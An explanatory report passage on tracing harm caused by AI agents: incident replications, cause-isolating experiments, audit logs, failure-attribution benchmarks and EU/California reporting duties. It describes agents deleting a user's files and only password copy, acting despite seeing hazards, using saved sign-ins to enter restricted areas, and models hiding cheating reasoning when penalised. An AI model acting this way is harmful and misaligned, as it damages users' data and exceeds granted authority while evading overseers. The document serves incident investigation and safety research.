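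GPT-5.6-luna may have avoided the first four failures because reports of them were in its training data. But when the researchers showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results.

### Harm without an attacker

Among the incidents that qualified for rebuilding, 72 had caused harm in real use, and 62 of these involved no attacker. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an attacker. Someone who learned about agents only from such demonstrations would prepare for attackers, who were absent from most of the real cases.

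Language models assigned these labels. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66. Even if all six disputed incidents involved an attacker, 56 of the 72, or 78%, would still have had none. The share without an attacker may still be too high, because attackers try to stay hidden, while a user who watches an agent delete files can report it the same day, and because the researchers excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious.

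An agent can do this kind of damage during a routine task. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up a folder containing some junk, project notes and the only copy of a company's live passwords. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file.

### Changing one thing before the harmful step

A matched control shows that a hazard contributed to the harm, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. To find out why, Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 runs that had ended in harm and stopped each one at the first harmful step. They had the same model choose its action at that step again five times. Then they made one edit to the model's input, such as adding a warning or removing the request for the step, and had it choose five more times.

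At least one edit removed the harm in 118 of the 208 runs. An edit counted only if it at least halved the harm, the 95% uncertainty intervals did not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length did not have the same effect. With only five choices sampled with the edit and five without it, an edit could meet this standard only by reducing the harmful choices from five to none. The experiment could therefore have missed weaker effects in the other 90 runs.

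| Explanation | Runs |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step or put pressure on the agent | 63 |
| The agent had not seen the hazard | 53 |
| The agent needed the user to repeat a rule | 32 |
| The agent followed text from a third party who was not an attacker | 21 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |
| The harm was a rare slip | 14 |

The first four explanations can overlap, and at least one of the first two applied in 94 of the 118 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of the 42 runs in which the agent acted despite seeing the hazard.

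Some of the remaining harm may have had an earlier cause. Shah argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. If an agent had already committed to a bad plan, an edit at the first harmful step could come too late to change that plan.

The researchers also took replications in which a model had caused harm in at least two of three runs, made one change at a time, and reran the whole session. After a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, but some other models still did so in up to 62%. When the researchers instead repeated the user's rule, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of runs. This supports Crane's complaint, after the PocketOS deletion, that a rule in a prompt is only advice.

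Instructions can matter more in other situations. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing one sentence about what Claude Code was authorised to do raised its rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. This is compatible with the result from Wang, Alam and colleagues, because they repeated the rule only in situations where the models had already failed often.

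### Is it the environment or the model?

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain only 2%. Replications differ in the user's task as well as the agent's permissions and tools, so not all of the 75% comes from configuration, and the figure is weaker support for the configuration reading than it appears. The 2% reflects only differences in the models' average harm rates, and two models with the same average can fail in different situations. The five models disagreed on 39 of the 108 replications, including the one of the Replit incident.

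In a reconstruction of part of the Hugging Face incident, one line in a configuration file affected whether agents asked for help. Half of the 70 agents in each run could not finish their task because they lacked a key. Of those 35 agents, 11 posted a request for help when the line listed a shared message board, and none did when it listed a read-only copy of the board. The reconstruction reproduces how the agents began to coordinate, but not how they later got into another company's systems.

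Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found that the choice of model mattered more than it did in ROGUE-AI. They gave six small open models hazardous tasks on nine database systems and counted the trials that ended in permanent loss. The rate varied about as much between models (3.0% to 16.8%) as between databases (zero to 15%). Apache Cassandra had no permanent losses in 432 trials because it takes a snapshot before deleting or emptying a table. Most of these models were much smaller than those in ROGUE-AI, so the choice of model may matter less among stronger ones.

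### What a replication cannot settle

The Replit experiment required none of the company's logs. Outsiders can often test a suspected cause this way if the public report describes that cause in enough detail. But showing that a cause can produce a kind of harm does not prove that it did so in a particular case.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the difference using a lawsuit by women who blamed a cholesterol drug for their diabetes. The women had to show both that the drug could cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. Even a perfect experiment usually gives only a range for the probability that the drug caused a particular woman's diabetes. Suppose agents lost the records in 50% of runs with a shared database and in 20% without one. The probability that the shared database caused any particular loss in the runs that used it would be at least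 1 − 20/50, or 60%, and could be as high as 100%.

If the harm cannot occur in any run without the hazard, the lower limit rises to 100%. ROGUE-AI's controls are designed to meet this condition, so there is little doubt about the cause inside the rebuilt incident. The calculation applies to the real event only if that event was similar enough to the rebuilt one, which is hard to check. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, notes that investigators can establish that Replit's agent acted, but perhaps not who authorised the action, which policy applied or what reasoning led to it.

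Two other replications may not have tested what caused the original incidents. In the rebuilt Medicare incident, the five models used a saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. But people still dispute whether the real site required a login. The rebuilt wallet transfer tests whether an agent will confuse units when it sends money, but Pash blamed a balance that his agent had forgotten. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, made the unit mistake, but this doesn't show whether Pash was right.

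A replication also cannot show who was responsible. It can show that separate databases would have saved the records, but not whether Replit should have provided them or Lemkin should have checked for them.

These experiments also do not measure how long harm stays hidden. The median run lasted 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model, and a program checked for damage as soon as the run ended. So a faulty setting that would have destroyed data a month later would have counted as harmless. Kaya and colleagues planned a class of delayed damage for their scripted tests, but left it out because it did not apply to the databases in that part of the study. Researchers could test for delayed damage by advancing a simulated clock and letting scheduled jobs run before the final check.

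### Errors in the replications themselves

Reports rarely include the system prompt, the model's version or the earlier conversation, so Wang, Alam and colleagues filled the gaps with neutral defaults. These defaults can make a failure less likely by leaving out whatever led the agent to it, or more likely, for instance by omitting a product's safeguards.

Language models built the replications and reviewed one another's work. In a test, the reviews and automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty replications, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall harm rates were similar, but only 6 of the 11 pairs of replications agreed on whether the failure recurred. The result for any one incident is therefore much less reliable than the average across incidents. In 7 replications, the control and hazard versions also differed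 in ways other than the hazard, so the hazard may not explain all of the difference in harm.

Within each class of failure, the researchers gave priority to incidents with a company's own postmortem or a vendor's confirmation. This is sensible, because an incident cannot be rebuilt accurately from a vague report, but it leaves out many of the cases whose causes are hardest to trace.

The cloud-computing version of Kiro's deletion at Amazon is one of the 12 replications that never reproduced the harm. The public accounts describe the deletion but little of what Kiro had read or done beforehand, so the failed attempt supports neither Amazon's account nor the newspaper's. If Amazon kept the record of that session, it could run a much better test by restoring the information Kiro had and changing only the engineer's permissions.

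## Logs and audit trails that let an investigator trace harm to an agent

Recreating an incident can show that a shared database or an overly powerful token is dangerous, but an investigator needs an audit trail from the original run to find out what the agent read and did on the day of the harm. The agent's own activity log is usually the most useful part of that trail. The trail may also need to include the logs of the programs the agent used, a list of its permissions and the documentation of its model.

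### Five questions for an investigator

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did an agent act, or was it a person or an ordinary script? | The log of the program that carried out the action, if agents have their own accounts |
| Which agent was it? | An identifier for that one running copy |
| On whose authority did it act? | The user's request, the agent's permissions and any approvals |
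| What input did it have? | The exact text the model received before it acted |
| Why did it act? | The model's written reasoning, the history of changes to the system and often a rerun |

If a company runs 40 copies of the same agent at once, a log entry that gives only the product's name doesn't show which copy acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends an identifier for each copy. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also recommends linking the identifier to the model version, the settings and a named human owner. The investigator can then question the owner, though the owner may have known nothing about the task that went wrong.

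An agent's reasons for acting are the hardest thing to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on developers to log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Much of this is available only in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. This reasoning is still better evidence than the agents' confessions at Replit and PocketOS, because a model writes it before anyone has accused the agent of anything.

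### One log entry, field by field

The invented wholesaler whose agent changed a discount rule on 1 March took 14 days to trace the wrong invoices to that change. Suppose the company had kept this entry:

| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 March, 14:02:07 | When the harmful act happened |
| Job | 5521, "win back small customers" | The task this step belonged to |
| Step and previous step | 31, following 30 | Where to look for earlier causes |
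| Agent | Pricing agent, copy 7, with its model version | Which agent acted |
| Acting for | Sales manager | Who delegated the task |
| Permission | Edit discount rules | What allowed the change |
| Tool | Billing program, "update rule" | How the agent made the change |
| Values | Rule 12, minimum order from $500 to $50 | What changed, and how to undo it |
| Input | Link to the full text sent to the model | What the agent had to go on |
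| Reasoning | "Rule 12 has expired, so I can reuse it" | The reason the model gave |
| Outcome | Completed | Whether the change took effect |

An accountant who saw discounts on small orders could find the change within minutes by searching the log for rule 12. The attribution delay for the system and the faulty step would shrink from 14 days to less than one.

Many logs would hold less than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for tasks that one agent passes to another. It includes the identities of both agents, the permissions, the parent task and the outcome, enough to show who asked whom to act. The record has no field for the values that changed or the text the agent had read. A company with only this record might learn that an agent had edited a discount rule, but not which rule or why.

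*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes a design that logs each action before it starts and again when it finishes or an error occurs. If the program crashes during the action, the first entry still shows what the agent was trying to do.

An agent that can delete files may also be able to delete its log, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot change it. Software can make later changes detectable by storing in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters entry 31, the code in entry 32 no longer matches. This method reveals changes to entries, but not whether they were accurate or complete when they were written.

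### Separating the possible causes

The wholesaler now knows what the agent did, but the action could have several causes. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's own errors. System factors include faults in the scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools. The agent's own errors, which they call cognitive errors, are overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly and carrying out a sound decision incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

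Suppose the agent had consulted a spreadsheet of discount rules. If the spreadsheet wrongly listed rule 12 as expired, the main cause was contextual. If the spreadsheet was right but the scaffolding cut off its last rows, the cause was in the system. If the model received the complete, correct spreadsheet but still treated the rule as expired, it made a cognitive error. The harmful command is the same in all three cases, so the investigator has to compare the original spreadsheet with the text that reached the model.

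Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the factors it can reveal. User prompts and web pages help identify contextual factors, while scaffolding logs and change histories help identify system factors. The model's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps help identify both of these as well as cognitive errors. No record on their list is specific to cognitive errors, so an investigator will often have to infer them after checking the instructions, tools and software.

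They recommend that an incident report include the exact model version, the tools involved and a version of the log without sensitive details. The developer would keep the full log for investigators who ask, and should also keep a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In the egg purchase, OpenAI's Operator used its own browser instead of the user's, so OpenAI was able to record the checkout page and the point where the missing confirmation should have appeared.

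### How an audit trail breaks

If the wholesaler's agent had logged in as the sales manager, the billing program would have recorded the edit as the manager's. The company could still match the time of the edit to the agent's log, but if that log was missing, the manager would appear responsible. Kiro reportedly worked this way at Amazon, using an engineer's access. If an agent has its own account and each record also names the person it acts for, investigators can distinguish the agent's actions from that person's.

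Shortening an agent's context can make its log misleading. While an agent was working in Summer Yue's inbox, the program replaced the early conversation with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. An investigator with only the original conversation might conclude that the agent had ignored her, or, with only the shortened text, that she had never given the instruction. The investigator needs both versions and the time of the replacement.

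Even with both the full and shortened histories, an investigator needs an experiment to tell whether the shortening changed what the agent did. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Min and colleagues rebuilt agents' situations at 590 points where a program had shortened the history. They continued each situation several times, both from the new summary and from a less shortened history, but didn't check whether the rebuilt situations fully matched the originals.

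Deleting logs early is most damaging to investigations of harm that surfaces slowly. OpenAI recorded the Medicare access incident 54 days after the access, by which time a 30-day rule like Anthropic's default would have deleted the log. Anthropic keeps records of detected policy violations for up to two years, but that helps only if the violation is detected before the log is deleted. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the companies store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer from the start when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts, which would help investigators trace harm that nobody noticed at first.

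When several companies are involved, each may delete its records at a different time. The wholesaler might hold the manager's request, the model vendor the text sent to the model, and the billing company the edit itself. An investigator could join the three logs if they all included the same job number. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such trails consistent. That works for the wholesaler, but agents with different owners can interact on a public website where nobody coordinates them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the two companies had to combine their records by hand.

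### What agent software records

*Right to History* (2026) finds that some widely used software for building agents falls short of these standards. It finds no audit log in AIOS, a system that schedules agents and manages their context. LangGraph can pause an agent for a person's decision, and OpenAI's development kit can require approval, but the paper argues that neither produces a history that an outsider could verify. It also argues that developers have built tools to limit agents but neglected tools to prove what agents did.

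The comparison covers only a few frameworks, and companies that build products with them can add their own logs. The paper also proposes its own system as a remedy, which is a reason to stress the gap. An ordinary log would have been enough for the wholesaler, and that is a lower standard than a verifiable history.

Proposals for auditing can also miss important events. *Auditable Agents* (2026) criticises an earlier scheme for following a model from training to deployment and monitoring. An agent's failure may depend on a repeated attempt, a task passed to another agent or a human approval, and records of the model's development would not show these.

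### Finding the faulty step in a complete log

Complete logs do not make the cause of a failure easy to find. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of groups of agents failing to answer a question. The logs came from 126 systems assembled by an algorithm and one designed by people. Each log in the collection, called Who&When, is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

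Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or roughly 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels, which they resolved by discussion. For example, if an agent failed to find a fact on the web, they had to visit the pages to check whether the fact was there.

The researchers then asked language models to find the errors. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. Showing a model the whole log worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time usually worked better for finding the step where the error occurred. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all the methods had close to 0% accuracy in finding the exact step.

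Later results are considerably better:

| Method | Correct step, algorithm-made systems | Correct step, human-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best method with GPT-4o, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o, 2026 | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt, 2026 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt, 2026 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows the error back through that map from the step where the failure becomes visible. The method also looks for agents stuck in a loop. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. When the researchers removed the backward tracing,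 accuracy on the human-designed system fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8. The percentages are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 logs, about half of the benchmark, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Still, recent models given a simple prompt do about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. They fail to identify the faulty step in roughly half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

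Part of the difficulty may be getting the model to give the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to locate the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, the classifier found the step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Investigators could use this technique only on a model whose internals they can access.

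The scores depend heavily on the test. *ASCon* (2026) reports finding the agent in 81.6% of cases and the step in 63.9% on a different collection. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that scores can be inflated because a program could do fairly well by learning where in a log the labelled step tends to occur. It also cites studies arguing that a failure often has no single decisive step.

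Failures in Who&When are probably harder to trace than many of the incidents described earlier, because its logs end in a wrong answer and the reader has to work out where things went wrong. At PocketOS, the deletion request was plainly the harmful step, and only its cause needed explaining. The benchmark more closely resembles cases where harm builds up over many steps or involves a group of agents, such as those that shared OpenAI's message board.

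### Rerunning an agent from a saved point

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an investigator cannot tell from reading a log whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. Like Wang, Alam and colleagues, they would change one item in what the agent sees and let it continue. However, they would start from a saved copy of the original run instead of a rebuilt incident. In the wholesaler's case, an investigator would restore the run at step 30, then run the agent several times with the original spreadsheet and several times with a corrected one. If the agent changes rule 12 only with the original spreadsheet, the spreadsheet caused the error.

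Replaying an agent's run requires a faithful copy of the original situation, which is hard to make. In one test, researchers saved an environment at 24 points and restored each one. They used a fixed program instead of a model to isolate the effect of copying. The environment made tools fail at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs departed from the original at 9 of the 24 points. When tools failed 20% of the time, they departed at 20 points.

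The saved copies left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. The copies still matched by the usual check, and comparing reruns would not have revealed the omission because reruns from the same copy agreed with one another. Once the researchers saved the position too, every restored run matched the original.

The final score was the same in all the runs, and the experiment did not test whether such differences would change a real model's decisions. An investigator may also be unable to repeat a run exactly when the model is on a vendor's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs. In that case, the investigator has to compare how often the harm occurs with each version of the history.

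### Legal duties in the European Union and California

Two laws that already apply, at least in part, require some developers to report incidents, and one of them also requires logs. Neither is likely to cover an ordinary mishap such as the one at PocketOS:

| Duty | Applies from | Who must comply | Covers the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (EU) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Probably not |
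| Report serious incidents (EU) | Formally 2 August 2026 | Providers of high-risk systems | Probably not |
| Report serious incidents (EU) | 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Probably not |
| Report critical safety incidents (California) | 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | No |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare case but too short for the flaw in Devin's code that was still there after more than a year.

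The logging duties were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A general coding agent or personal assistant is not usually a high-risk system, so these duties may never apply to it.

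The amendment did not postpone the Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. The duty probably has little effect so far, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents. The chapter of the *EU AI Act* on these models has applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment left it in place. This duty could cover a grave incident involving an agent that runs on such a model. However, harm to health, property or fundamental rights must be serious to count under the Act, so a weekend of lost bookings followed by a full recovery would probably not qualify.

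A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asked developers to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that kept poor logs would therefore have less to report. The 2026 amendment partly addresses this by letting the EU's AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep data needed for an investigation, but such an order cannot recover logs the company has already deleted.

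California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report an incident in any of these cases:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
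- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

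None of the database deletions or unwanted purchases comes close to meeting the definition. The Medicare access probably doesn't meet it either, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The period starts when they discover the incident, so the rule does not shorten the time it takes to detect one. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare access, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, 14 days before it wrote on 10 September.

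The California reports will not help outside researchers much either. The form has a field for the date of the incident, but the law does not require the dates when it was discovered or explained. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators may leave out what companies consider trade secrets. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

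### Are agents easier to trace than chatbots?

Harm from an agent is easier to trace than harm from a chatbot, provided that the agent has its own account and somebody keeps the logs. A tool can record the command an agent sends it, as Railway's system did at PocketOS, while records of what a person did after reading a chatbot's answer rarely mention the chatbot.

An agent's behaviour is often harder to explain than a chatbot's. A chatbot's conversation may contain most of what an investigator needs to see why it gave a particular answer, but an agent's action can depend on many earlier steps. An investigator may therefore trace harm to an agent within minutes and still not know why it acted. With a chatbot, the investigator may easily see the faulty answer but be unsure how it affected the reader.

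Log storage is probably affordable for agents that work with text. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps a day and sends its model about 400 kilobytes of text at each step. Saving every input in full would take 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. But most of each input repeats the one before. If only 8 kilobytes are new at each step, saving only the new text would take 4 megabytes a day, or about 1.5 gigabytes a year. Screenshots from a browsing agent would need much more space.

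Privacy is a more serious objection. A full log of Yue's agent would contain messages from people who never agreed to let an AI company store them, and a coding agent's log may contain passwords. Someone who stole these logs could do more damage than many of the incidents the logs help explain. Companies may also worry that a detailed log will be used against them in court, and Ezell and colleagues note that the law on this is unclear.

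One compromise is to delete the full text after 30 days and keep a short entry for longer, with the time, agent, permission, tool and changed values. With that entry, the wholesaler could still have found the change to rule 12 on 8 April and reversed it. But without the full text, it could not have checked what the model had read, so it might never have learned whether to correct the spreadsheet, repair the scaffolding or stop using the agent.
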